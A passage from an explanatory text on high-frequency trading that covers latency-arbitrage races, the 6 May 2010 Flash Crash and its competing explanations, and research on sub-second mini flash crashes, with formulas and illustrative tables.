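Aquilina and colleagues divided the profits from races by the value of all trading and called the result a latency arbitrage tax. It came to 0.42 basis points, or 0.53 when they divided by only the value of trades outside races. At the higher rate, someone who buys £10,000 of shares pays about 53 pence, and a pension fund that trades £10 billion a year pays about £530,000.

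"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" estimates the effect of eliminating sniping by dividing the tax, 0.53 basis points, by the half-spread that market makers collected outside races, a little over 3 basis points. The result is about 17%. The cost of liquidity would fall by that much if market makers no longer had these losses to cover and competition made them pass on the saving. Frequent batch auctions, a market design Budish had already proposed, are meant to achieve this. The 17% relies on the model, though, and nobody has observed the same London market without the races.

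The results also depend on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. With a window of 50 microseconds, the researchers missed firms that were slightly slower but still competing. With 3 milliseconds, they probably included some traders who were reacting to newer information.

| Measure | Main estimate | Range under other definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of FTSE 350 volume in races | 21% | 10% to 44% |
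| Tax on all trading (basis points) | 0.42 | 0.20 to 0.74 |
| Fall in the cost of liquidity without races | 17% | 7% to 42% |
| Annual prize in the world's share markets | About $5 billion | $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion |

Even by the lowest figures, the race is substantial. The method also misses firms that see they are too late and don't send an order.

The global figure of $5 billion is the weakest of the four. The estimate for Britain alone is about £60 million a year. The researchers reached the global figure by applying the London tax to trading volumes around the world, and they acknowledge that this ignores differences between markets. In the United States, for example, the same share trades in many more places, which could create more races. The global figure also excludes futures, bonds and currencies, where prices are often closely linked and there may be many opportunities to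 snipe.

### Cheaper trading and faster trading

Defenders of fast trading reply that automation has made trading much cheaper overall, and the evidence for this is good. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* cites a 2011 study by Hendershott and colleagues that found algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative. Aquilina and colleagues agree that electronic trading clearly reduced costs.

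Both sides can be right, because a market can have automated market makers without rewarding the first message to arrive. Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds. The large benefits of replacing people with computers are therefore weak evidence that replacing a fast computer with a slightly faster one helps much.

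The writer Michael Lewis called the market "rigged", while the head of a lobby group for high-frequency traders called widespread latency arbitrage a "myth". Aquilina and colleagues find some support for each view. A tax of half a basis point is too small for households to worry about, but the winners of the races earn billions of dollars a year, which gives them a strong interest in keeping the market as it is.

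### Does the faster trader always earn more?

Simulations suggest that speed doesn't help every kind of trader. *Fools Rush In* (Hanifan and Cartlidge, 2019) describes a simulated exchange with equal numbers of buyers and sellers. Each trader had a private limit on what it would pay or accept, and one of several standard trading programs chose its prices. Hanifan and Cartlidge varied how quickly the programs could act.

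One program, Shaver, improves on the best price in the book by one penny. Another, Giveaway, immediately offers its maximum price. Shaver earned more against Giveaway when it was slower, because it could wait for Giveaway's generous offers and take advantage of them. Against ZIP, a program that adjusts its profit margin in response to market activity, Shaver did better when it was faster.

Adaptive-Aggressive, a more sophisticated program that researchers had long regarded as the best in the literature, beat Shaver when both had equal chances to act. But it took 9.5 microseconds to compute a response, compared with 6.9 for Shaver, and Shaver earned significantly more once the simulation accounted for this difference.

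None of this contradicts the London findings. The simulated traders were bargaining in a market with constant underlying supply and demand, so no public news made everyone's quotes stale at once. A trader who is choosing a price may gain by waiting to see what others do, but a sniper who waits gets nothing because the profit is obvious and somebody else will take it.

The defeat of Adaptive-Aggressive is relevant to crowding. If a few microseconds of extra computation lose firms more than they gain, firms have a reason to choose simple strategies even when their hardware could run more complex ones. *Time Matters* (Hanifan, Watson and colleagues, 2021) describes what may follow, using the example of a program that won a trading tournament in 1990. The program let others negotiate, then jumped in to "steal the deal" once their prices were close. This worked well for one program, but when too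 many traders wait like this, too few are left to help find the right price, and the market becomes less efficient.

### The race since 2015

The London messages are more than a decade old, and the fastest firms have become faster since. On Eurex in 2025, the leading firms' best reaction times were all within 43 nanoseconds of each other. The usual winning margin in London was over a hundred times larger, although it measures the gap between two messages in a race, which isn't quite the same as a gap between firms' best reaction times.

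Other recent studies mostly have to infer races from public data. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* found events microseconds apart on CME, the American futures exchange, and considers races the leading explanation, but couldn't confirm this because CME's public feed leaves out failed attempts. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) found a sharp peak at about 29 microseconds in the distribution of times between order book events. That is roughly how long it takes for a message to leave the exchange and a reply to arrive if the trader decides almost instantly, so the peak probably consists of the first orders to arrive in races.

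Cryptocurrency markets seem to be going through an earlier stage of the same process. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) measured the time between the first and second steps of two-step arbitrage trades on the exchange Binance. In the early months, volume in one common type of trade was most concentrated at 70 to 80 milliseconds. By the end, almost all of that volume took less than 10. Profits per trade fell over the same period, as one would expect if more firms were competing for the same opportunities, though the study offers this explanation only as a hypothesis.

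American share markets also have a problem that London's single order book did not. Some traders there buy data directly from each exchange, while others rely on a slower feed that combines prices from all of them. According to *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026), the direct feeds arrived within tens of microseconds in 2015 and 2016, while the combined feed took about 1,128 microseconds, though it has since become faster. A trader who profits from that gap sees the news before others, whereas the London races occur even among firms that see it at the same time.

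### From a tax to a crash

Aquilina and colleagues used message data from London to show that firms race and that other traders pay for it. They didn't set out to test whether racing makes the market more likely to collapse, and the data don't establish that it does. They detected about three million races in 43 days. The busiest day had 144,000 races, twice the average, but the tax that racing imposed on all trading never rose above 0.54 basis points. The cost of racing grew roughly in line with trading.

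That is only mildly reassuring, because the tax can't be measured unless somebody leaves a quote in the book to snipe. If market makers withdrew for fear of sniping, there would be fewer races and less profit from them, and the tax might fall while the market became more fragile.

Speed races could plausibly contribute to systemic risk. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) predicts that when stale quotes become more common, fast traders will take more liquidity and supply less of it. Prices that move quickly produce more stale quotes, so sniping could thin out the book just when the market needs depth. Budish, Cramton and Shim made a related argument in a letter to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an American regulator. They expected batch auctions, which would curb speed races, to deepen the market, and thought that this would probably make small flash crashes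 less likely. They inferred this from their theory rather than from observation.

A better test would compare shares whose traders have the same incentives but receive information at different speeds. The Shenzhen Stock Exchange in China creates these differences in speed by accident. It sends out order data through ten channels, and when trading opens, a rush of messages clogs some of them for 30 to 90 seconds. *Tracking High-Frequency Trading Activity in China and Its Effects on Market Quality* (2026) compares shares on different channels within the same second, so news that affects the whole market can't explain the differences between them. This design can isolate the effect of faster data on ordinary trading, but crashes are so rare that one may never happen while only some channels are clogged.

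## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, prices in the American stock market fell by more than 5% in under five minutes, then regained most of the loss within half an hour. A very fast, deep fall followed by a quick recovery is called a flash crash, and this one is known simply as the Flash Crash. Writers who worry about speed races often cite it. High-frequency traders were heavily involved, but the race between them is only one of several possible causes and probably not the main one.

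The fullest account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), which the staffs of two American regulators published nearly five months after the crash. The regulators were the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees trading in shares.

### From 2:32 to 2:45

The trouble began in E-mini futures, contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was worth $50 times the index, or roughly $55,000 that day. Investors were worried about Greek government debt, and many had already pulled back. CFTC and SEC staff found that buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion by about 2:30 p.m. Eastern time.

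At 2:32, a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. The staff didn't name the company, but it was Waddell & Reed, an old mutual fund firm in Kansas, according to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*. The program aimed to sell 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, so if 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 1,800 in the next. It had no minimum price and no schedule.

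For the first few minutes, HFT firms, long-term investors and arbitrageurs absorbed the sales. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis while selling the shares in the index, or SPY, a fund that tracks it, which passed the selling pressure on to the stock market. By 2:41 the HFT firms had bought about 3,300 more contracts than they had sold, and they began to reduce that position. From 2:41 through 2:44 they sold about 2,000 more contracts than they bought, and the E-mini's price fell by about 3%.

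Then the HFT firms traded mostly with each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The investigators called this "hot-potato" trading because the same contracts kept passing from one firm to the next. Trading volume can be high in this way even when hardly anybody is willing to hold what is for sale.

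By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the morning's level. Just before then, the price had fallen 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in roughly half a second on sales of only 1,100 contracts, according to Duffy (2010), who testified to the Senate for CME, the exchange's owner. Those contracts were worth less than $60 million, in a market that had traded billions of dollars' worth that day.

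The fall triggered Stop Logic, an automatic safeguard against chains of stop orders. A stop order is an instruction to sell once the price drops to a chosen level, so one sale can trigger another. If such a chain would move the E-mini by more than 6 points, the exchange halts trading for five seconds. Traders could still add, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange then matched the waiting orders in an auction to find a new starting price. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price soon began to rise.

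### Shares for a penny

The worst disruption in many individual shares came later. Trading firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far too quickly, so that someone could check the data. CFTC and SEC staff interviewed these firms and found that some had widened their spreads, some had offered to trade fewer shares, and others had stopped trading.

The firms had good reasons to be careful. Some public quotes were arriving up to 35 seconds late, so a firm that also bought data directly from the exchanges could see two very different prices for the same share. The staff concluded that late quotes hadn't caused the crash, though the confusion gave firms another reason to stop trading. Firms also feared that exchanges would cancel trades at the most abnormal prices. A firm that had bought cheap shares and sold futures against them might then lose the shares but still hold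 the futures position, which would lose money as prices recovered.

Some market makers had a duty to quote prices at all times. They could meet it with "stub quotes", such as an offer to buy at one cent or to sell at $99,999.99, which they never expected anyone to accept. Once the realistically priced orders were gone, the stub quotes were the best prices left in the order book. Market orders from ordinary investors, including stop orders that the fall had triggered, traded at those prices.

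Preliminary figures that SEC and CFTC (2010) staff presented later in May suggest that prices often skipped intermediate levels as they fell. Staff counted 1,109 trades at prices 80% to 90% down, but 11,510 at more than 90% down. The latter involved about 3.6 million shares, which sold for a total of $558,000, or 16 cents each. According to the final report, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices.

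By 3:08, the E-mini was nearly back to where it had been before the drop, and most shares had returned to sensible prices.

### How trading volume could speed up the selling

The selling program treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, but its own sales could create some of that trading. If it sells one contract to firm A, which sells it to firm B, which sells it to firm C, the exchange records three trades, although only one new contract has come onto the market. The program then increases its sales in response to all three trades.

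A simple equation shows how far this could go. Let S be the number of contracts the program sells in a minute, k the number of times each of those contracts trades during that minute (counting the program's own sale), and B all other trading. The next minute's sales are

S_next = 0.09 × (B + k × S)

Each extra sale in one minute leads to 0.09k extra sales in the next, and those lead to further sales in the minute after. If 0.09k is below 1, each round of extra sales is smaller than the last, and S settles at 0.09B / (1 − 0.09k). If k is more than 1/0.09, or about 11, each round is larger than the last, and sales keep growing until the order runs out.

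In the table, B stays at 20,000 contracts a minute and the program starts by selling 1,800. These numbers are invented to illustrate the loop and are not estimates of what happened on the day.

| Times each contract trades (k) | Sales in minute 5 | Level at which sales would settle | Minute in which 75,000 are sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,978 | 1,978 | 39 |
| 5 | 3,212 | 3,273 | 24 |
| 10 | 7,371 | 18,000 | 11 |
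| 12 | 10,560 | Never settles | 8 |

The loop can do harm well below the limit of 11. If each contract trades ten times instead of once, the program finishes in under a third of the time, which leaves buyers much less time to arrive.

The post *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* appeared the day after the staff report. In positive feedback, a change causes more change in the same direction, whereas the traders in the earlier delay equation were trying to correct a wrong price and acted too late. Themis Trading, a brokerage firm critical of HFT, blamed the crash mostly on positive feedback. It argued that the order itself was not the problem and that hot-potato trading made the program sell everything in about 20 minutes.

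That may be partly right, but it is hard to check. Dividing total trading by the program's sales doesn't give k, because a program that hits a 9% target will produce a ratio of about 11 on any day, whatever the other traders do. Finding k would require knowing how much those traders would have traded without the order.

Speed matters in this loop because a firm that holds each contract for one second can pass contracts on more often than a firm that holds each for ten seconds. But a minimum price, or a cap on the number of contracts sold per minute, would have stopped the loop from escalating no matter how fast everyone else traded.

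### What the fast traders did

The best evidence on the fast traders comes from *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017). *The Flash Crash* uses records of every regular trade in the main E-mini contract during the daytime sessions of 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on both sides, and sorts more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded.

To count as an intermediary, an account had to buy and sell throughout the day while holding very little. Its end-of-day position could average no more than 5% of what it had traded, and its minute-to-minute position had to stay within even tighter limits. The researchers labelled the 16 most active intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. They based these labels on trading in the three days before the crash, so an account that behaved differently on 6 May stayed in its group.

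Among the other accounts, Fundamental Buyers and Sellers ended the day with net purchases or sales equal to at least 15% of their trading volume. Small Traders traded fewer than ten contracts. Opportunistic Traders were all the remaining accounts, and probably included many of the arbitrageurs.

| Group | Accounts on 6 May | Share of trading, 3–5 May | Share of trading, 6 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Frequency Traders | 16 | 34.2% | 28.6% |
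| Market Makers | 179 | 10.5% | 9.0% |
| Fundamental Buyers | 1,263 | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Fundamental Sellers | 1,276 | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Opportunistic Traders | 5,808 | 30.8% | 40.1% |
| Small Traders | 6,880 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The High Frequency Traders stayed in the E-mini market on the day of the crash. Their share of trading fell, but total trading more than doubled, so they traded about 77% more contracts than on an average day that week. They held little of what they bought. Their combined position never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the Market Makers' never exceeded 1,500. An order for 75,000 contracts was far more than either group was prepared to hold.

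Kirilenko and colleagues then tested whether the two groups changed their behaviour during the fall. For each second, they compared the change in a group's holdings with price changes in that second and the 20 before it. Outside the crash, the High Frequency Traders bought about 31 contracts for every tick (a quarter of an index point) that the price rose in the same second, and sold about 31 for every tick it fell. During the crash the figure was about 33, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

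The Market Makers normally bought about 15 contracts in the same second for every tick the price fell. During the crash they bought only about one in that second and made up the difference over roughly the next 15 seconds. These intermediaries, already the slower ones, therefore took even longer to buy as the price fell, at a time when it could drop more than 1% in half a second.

The fast traders usually traded in the direction the price was moving, at least from one second to the next. This may do little harm when many others are ready to trade, but much more when the order book is almost empty. They could therefore have contributed to the fall even if they acted as usual. The test for a change in their behaviour also wasn't very sensitive. The fall lasted only 808 seconds, and the test could easily have missed a change of up to about 14 contracts per tick, nearly half the normal figure.

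In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that High Frequency Traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of others. The abstract of the published version no longer includes that claim. In it, the researchers say that these traders' trading pattern did not change as prices fell. In the text, they decline to infer causes from that pattern because holdings and prices affect each other. This seems the safer reading.

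The same records do contain signs of a speed race. On the three days before the crash, High Frequency Traders accounted for 34% of the contracts that traders sold by accepting the best bid. Their share was 55% of the last 100 such sales before the bid fell, and only 15% of the first 100 after it. One would expect this pattern from firms that snipe stale quotes. The pattern was weaker on 6 May, when their share was 39% just before the bid fell, compared with 26% overall.

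Unlike the London researchers, Kirilenko and colleagues had no record of orders that failed to trade, so they couldn't count the losers of these races. Their evidence shows that the fast firms were usually early, both on calm days and on the day of the crash.

### The large order and the other suspects

Waddell & Reed denied that its order was to blame. In a statement in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the firm said it was one of about 250 firms trading E-minis during the fall. It believed the market could normally absorb trades of that size easily, and added that the price had risen during part of its selling.

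The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, which left 40,000 to sell after the pause, while the price was rising. A large order that follows the same crude rule can't crash the market by itself if enough buyers are present.

Still, the order looks very large beside the other figures. During the fall, Fundamental Sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than Fundamental Buyers bought, almost exactly the number that the program sold in the same period. Without the order, long-term buying and selling would have been close to balanced if everyone else had behaved the same way, though they might not have.

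The investigators also found that the same fund manager had sold a similar number of contracts within the previous year, using a mixture of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 took more than five hours to sell, and no crash followed. HFT firms were racing each other in that period too, so the race alone can't explain why only the later order ended in a crash. However, the comparison involves only two orders, and traders were much more nervous on 6 May.

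People have disagreed about how aggressive the order was. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the seller only posted offers and never accepted others' bids. As Kirilenko and colleagues note, the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen later studied the seller's trades and found that half its sell orders were market orders.

A different suspect emerged in 2015, when American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' home in London, with spoofing. A spoofer places orders that he plans to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply and demand. According to the CFTC's complaint, Sarao's program kept nearly $200 million of sell orders a little above the market price for more than two hours on 6 May. These orders made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the book, and the program moved them thousands of times so that nobody would trade with them.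 He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

Those orders could have frightened buyers away or encouraged others to sell. But according to the complaint, Sarao switched the program off at about 2:40, a minute before the steepest part of the fall. He may have helped to weaken the market, but somebody else was selling when prices fell fastest. He also wasn't competing to be first, since the program was designed to avoid trading. Kirilenko and colleagues' data can't be used to determine how much influence he had, because they omit orders that never traded.

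In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen suggest another explanation, that arbitrage between markets broke down. When the E-mini is cheaper than SPY, arbitrageurs normally buy the E-mini and sell SPY, so someone selling E-minis in effect draws on buyers in both markets. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller has to rely on the E-mini's own buyers. In *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, published in INSEAD Knowledge, Yueshen later compared this kind of breakdown to the mild first waves of an earthquake and argued that people should watch for it more closely.

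The explanation fits the empty order book at 2:45, but Menkveld and Yueshen call their own evidence "suggestive". Arbitrage must also have worked for much of the fall, because Kirilenko and colleagues found that Opportunistic Traders, many of them probably arbitrageurs, took up most of the imbalance between long-term sellers and buyers. Firms were buying faster connections partly to compete for this arbitrage, so if it failed on 6 May, the harm came from firms withdrawing from the race.

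Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010), in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*, tried to explain why the buyers left. They describe order flow as "toxic" when a market maker keeps trading with people who know more than it does, and so keeps losing money. To measure this, they divide trading into batches of equal size and see how lopsided each one is:

VPIN = Σ|buys − sells| / (n × V)

The volume-synchronized probability of informed trading (VPIN) measures the imbalance between trades started by buyers and trades started by sellers. Easley and colleagues calculate it by dividing trading into batches with equal numbers of contracts. Each batch's score is the difference between the number of contracts in buyer-started and seller-started trades, divided by the batch size, and VPIN is the average score across batches. If buyers start the trades for 300 contracts in a batch of 1,000 and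 sellers start the trades for the other 700, the batch's score is 0.4. Easley and colleagues report that VPIN rose in the days and hours before the crash. They think the crash might not have happened if market makers had kept trading, and they proposed a contract based on VPIN to help market makers manage the risk.

Andersen and Bondarenko, in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, dispute nearly all of this. They found that VPIN peaked after the crash, that it predicted short-term volatility poorly, and that what predictive power it had was mostly mechanical. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) replied that they didn't recommend the method the critics had attacked.

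Much of the argument is about how to tell buys from sells, since ordinary data don't always record who started a trade. In a later paper, *Assessing Measures of Toxic Order Flow and Early Warning Signals for Market Turbulence*, Andersen and Bondarenko checked the VPIN method against a more accurate record and found that it did worse than a standard rule based on whether the price went up or down. They had less to gain from the answer than VPIN's inventors, who, according to strategy+business, had applied for a patent and were urging regulators to adopt VPIN.

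Even if VPIN did rise before the crash, it can't identify what was making the market lopsided. A fund that sells $4.1 billion of futures as a hedge may have no private information, but its order raises VPIN just as an informed trader's would. VPIN may help explain why market makers became afraid, but it is much weaker evidence of what started the crash.

### How much was the race to blame?

The sell order and the shortage of buyers explain more of the fall than the speed race does. The program executing the order sold about 35,000 contracts as prices fell, while the HFT firms sold a net total of about 2,000 during the steep phase. More than half of the morning's buy orders had disappeared before the program started.

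The HFT firms' sale of those 2,000 contracts could have done disproportionate harm because few buyers were left. The firms' trading with each other may also have led the program to sell faster. These are the two most plausible ways fast trading made the crash worse, and both are hard to quantify.

Neither depends entirely on racing. A trader who fears losses will want to sell quickly even if there is no prize for being first. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a model in which staying in the market all the time costs market makers money, so they choose to take on too little risk to absorb a sudden wave of sales. Prices can then crash without any bad news, even if no trader is faster than another.

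Haldane's argument about withdrawal also fits the crash in individual shares better than the crash in the E-mini market. The fastest firms in the E-mini market kept trading to the end but refused to hold much. Many firms did stop trading in individual shares, where some prices fell to a penny. Their pauses were safety checks that a firm concerned only with winning races would have left out. Each pause probably protected the firm that used it, but together the pauses left investors' orders with nothing to trade against except stub quotes.

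Haldane's other claim, that racing drives out slower market makers beforehand, can't be tested with records from a few days in May, and nobody has shown that it happened in the E-mini market.

### Twenty minutes of wrong prices

Kirilenko and colleagues call the Flash Crash a "systemic intraday event", and it easily meets part of the test for a systemic failure. Trouble in a single futures contract spread to the stock market, where hundreds of securities stopped trading at meaningful prices, and at about 2:50 p.m. the market was not working for people who wanted to sell them.

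The failure was short, and few trades took place at the most extreme prices. CFTC and SEC staff calculated that over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. The E-mini finished the day about 3% down. Nearly all investors could ignore the event by the evening, so it was systemic only in a limited sense. A banking crisis, by contrast, can leave people without work or credit for years.

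The speed of the recovery suggests that prices fell because the market had briefly run short of willing buyers. If companies had suddenly become worth less, prices would have stayed low. Instead, buyers began to return after trading in the E-mini paused for five seconds. This is one reason regulators later introduced more trading halts.

Some investors were left with losses even though prices recovered quickly. Exchanges cancelled only the trades that were at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. An investor whose stop order sold $40 shares at $15 got them back, but one whose order sold at $18, a loss of 55%, did not.

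The timing was also lucky, because the crash happened more than an hour before the stock market closed and prices had time to return to normal. Futures traders settle gains and losses in cash every day, using prices from near the end of trading. If the E-mini had collapsed just before the close, those payments might have been based on the crash price, and some firms could have owed far more cash that evening than they had available.

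## Price jumps too fast for people to stop

During the Flash Crash, an exchange had time to stop trading for five seconds and let buyers return. But prices of individual shares also jump several times a day in well under a second, too fast for anyone to react. People who worry about speed races cite these jumps as evidence that machines already move prices with nobody in control. However, a single large order hitting a thin order book can explain many of the jumps, and most affect only one company's shares.

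An ultrafast extreme event is a price move of more than 0.8% in one direction, over about ten or more trades, within 1.5 seconds. A $50 share, for example, would have to fall by more than 40 cents without ticking up. The market data company Nanex devised this test in 2010. Many researchers call the events mini flash crashes, although about half of them are upward spikes.

### 18,520 jumps in five years

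Johnson and colleagues searched American share prices from January 2006 to early February 2011 and found 18,520 of these price jumps, or about 14 per trading day across the whole market. In November 2009, shares in the bond insurer Ambac fell 14% in 25 milliseconds, over 20 consecutive downward ticks. In October 2010, shares in the computer maker Super Micro rose 26%, also in 25 milliseconds. Very short jumps were the most common, with about ten times as many lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds as lasting 900 to 1,000.

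The researchers then looked for a point at which people drop out and machines take over. They used the fact that price moves over longer periods tend to follow a power law, in which each doubling in size makes a move rarer by the same factor. If 2% moves are eight times rarer than 1% moves, then 8% moves are eight times rarer than 4% moves.

Events that lasted more than a second fitted a power law well. When the researchers added shorter events, the fit broke down, at around 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. These roughly match the reaction times of a chess grandmaster and an ordinary person. Johnson and colleagues concluded that people help set prices above these durations and that machines alone set them below. They suggested that the threshold is lower for crashes because most investors own shares, so a sudden fall alarms them more than a sudden rise and they react to it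 as fast as they can.

This reading is ingenious, but the match with reaction times is indirect evidence, because the data don't identify who traded. The number of events may also partly explain the change in fit. A statistical test rarely rejects a power law when it has only a few events, and there were far fewer long events than short ones. Adding the short events would make any misfit easier to detect, even if the same kinds of traders caused both. The researchers report that other measures show the same change, but those measures might have the same problem.

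They also found that the ten shares with the most events were all in financial institutions, and that events became more frequent around the 2008 collapse. They compare the jumps to tiny cracks in an aircraft's fuselage, which can appear before the whole piece breaks. But it is at least as likely that the crisis caused the jumps. Bank shares were risky to hold in 2008, so market makers had good reason to keep few orders in the book, which makes large jumps easier.

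### How simple programs could form a crowd

To explain the short events, Johnson and colleagues used a model in which agents (people or programs) repeatedly compete for something that not all of them can have. Each round works as follows:

1. Everyone sees the same record of the last m price moves, written as 1 for a rise and 0 for a fall. If m is 3, there are eight possible records, from 000 to 111.
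2. A strategy gives an instruction, buy or sell, for every possible record. Eight records allow 256 such sets of instructions, but many are nearly identical. The model counts only the 2^(m+1) strategies that differ substantially, which is 16 when m is 3.
3. Each of the N agents holds at least two strategies and uses whichever has done best lately. An agent whose strategies have all done badly sits out the round.
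4. The agents' orders move the price, which adds a new digit to the record, and the next round begins.

The important quantity is η, the number of strategies divided by the number of agents. With 100 agents and m = 3, there are 16 strategies and η is 0.16, so about six agents share each one. With m = 9, there are 1,024 strategies and η is about 10, so few agents share a strategy.

A program that must respond almost instantly can't search a long price history, so its m has to be small. "There are relatively few things that an ultrafast algorithm will do," Johnson said in *Researchers find sudden rise* (2013), a University of Miami press release. He described the result as a "cyber mob" attacking one part of the market.

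The researchers give formulas for σ, the standard deviation of the price changes. When strategies are crowded (η below 1) and each agent holds two of them, σ is at least

N × √(1 − 2^(−2(m+1))) / √(3 × 2^(m+1))

and at most √2 times that. When strategies are not crowded (η above 1), it is about

√N × √(1 − N / 2^(m+1))

For N = 100 and m = 3, the first formula gives 100/√48, or about 14, and the upper limit is about 20. For N = 100 and m = 9, the second formula gives 10 × √(1 − 100/1,024), or about 9.5. These are numbers of surplus buy or sell orders, not cents.

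| Agents (N) | Memory (m) | Strategies | Agents per strategy | Size of fluctuations (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 16 | 6.3 | 14 to 20 |
| 400 | 3 | 16 | 25 | 58 to 81 |
| 100 | 9 | 1,024 | 0.1 | 9.5 |
| 400 | 9 | 1,024 | 0.4 | 15.6 |

The number of agents matters much more in a crowd than among traders who act independently. If 100 traders each toss a coin to decide whether to buy or sell one share, most of their orders cancel out, and the typical surplus is √100, or 10 shares. Quadrupling the number of traders to 400 only doubles the typical surplus, to 20 shares.

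If the 100 traders are instead split into 16 equal groups and each group tosses one coin, each group trades 6.25 shares at a time. The typical surplus is √16, or four groups' worth, which is 25 shares. With 400 traders there are still 16 coins, but each group is four times as large, so the surplus is 100 shares. The model's figures are lower because some strategies are exact opposites, and the agents following them partly cancel each other out.

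The model can also produce a sudden crash without any news. Suppose the last three moves were all down, so the record reads 000, and the most popular strategies respond to 000 by selling. The price falls again, which leaves the record at 000, and the same agents sell again. Johnson and colleagues calculate how many rounds this lasts from the strategies' scores so far. A fall of 20 rounds at two milliseconds each would last 40 milliseconds. If the popular strategies respond just as strongly to 111 (three upward moves) by buying, the price can rebound without any outside cause.

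In the model, the jumps are smaller when the agents' strategies are more varied. Adding agents with randomly chosen strategies reduces the jumps by a factor of up to √2, and adding agents who do the opposite of the crowd reduces them much more.

No agent in this model is rewarded for acting first, because all the agents move together in each round. The model accounts for the race only by assuming that it forces programs to be simple. That assumption is plausible for the very fastest chips, but the paper includes no measurements of m for real trading programs.

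The table also keeps N the same while m changes, although in the theory, people drop out at short timescales, which should lower N. With only 20 programs and m = 3, strategies would still be crowded, but σ would be only about 3 to 4, less than half the figure for 100 agents with long memories. The model therefore produces bigger jumps at high speed only if many programs are still trading. In London, six firms accounted for most of the racing, though each could have been running many programs. Twenty programs could still move the price a long way if few orders were waiting in the book, but the shortage of orders would then explain the move at least as much as the crowded strategies would.

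### One order can be enough

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, blame the crashes on the way American rules divide trading in the same share among many exchanges. Their explanation does not depend on crowd behaviour.

Under these rules, a trader can't simply ignore a better price on another exchange. But the rules protect only the best price on each exchange, not orders at worse prices. A trader in a hurry can use an intermarket sweep order to tell an exchange to fill the order immediately, because the trader has already sent orders to take the best prices elsewhere.

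Suppose exchange A has buy orders for 1,100 shares, 100 at each cent from $10.00 down to $9.90. Exchange B has buy orders for 100 shares at $10.00 and 5,000 at $9.99. A trader sends a sweep order for 100 shares to B and another for 1,100 to A. The order at B takes the protected $10.00 bid, so the order at A can fill at every price down to $9.90, even though B still has a buyer for 5,000 shares at $9.99. This 1% fall on A, through ten downward ticks in a few milliseconds, is an ultrafast extreme event, though a single trader caused it and no other program reacted.

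Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 price jumps from September to November 2008 and May 2010. On average, the price moved 2.45% in about 19 trades and 0.4 seconds. They attributed 68% of the jumps to sweep orders and another 5% to exchanges automatically passing on part of an order, and could not classify the rest.

Johnson and colleagues had doubted that a trading rule was responsible, because crashes and spikes were about equally common. That is a good argument against blaming a rule that applies only to falling prices, but not against the sweep order explanation, because a large buyer can clear out the sell orders on one exchange in the same way.

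Racing could still play a part, since traders use sweep orders to avoid waiting for an exchange to look for the best price. Ordinary investors can't send these orders directly, and Golub and colleagues think HFT firms are the likely source. But they call this speculation, and inferred it from who has access to the orders and how fast the jumps are, not from records of who sent them.

Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, tested the role of large orders more directly. They found 5,529 events in 2007 and 2008 among companies in the S&P 500, using a two-second limit because their data recorded times only to the second. For each event, they looked for the largest single change in the best bid or ask, since one large order should move the price in one big step, while many programs sending small orders should move it in many small steps.

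A single order moved the quote by at least 0.5% in 57% of crashes and 60% of spikes. This result is often shortened to the claim that large orders triggered 60% of events. A single order moved the quote by at least 0.8%, enough to meet the size requirement by itself, in 40% of crashes and 45% of spikes. Several orders mattered in the remaining events, which were more than half of the total. But the events in which one order was enough are hard to attribute to many participants acting together, and Braun and colleagues reject Johnson's conclusion that fast programs reacting to each other must be responsible.

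"Large" here means large compared with the orders waiting in the book. Goldman Sachs shares had 124 events in 2008, and Apple shares had nine. Braun and colleagues compared typical order books for the two stocks and found many empty price levels in Goldman's, while Apple's was densely filled. An order that barely moved Apple's price could therefore have sent Goldman's across several empty levels.

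### Why the book was thin

More recent data support this explanation. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) studied 100 heavily traded American shares in 2014 and 100 in 2021, with 81 companies in both groups. It found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021.

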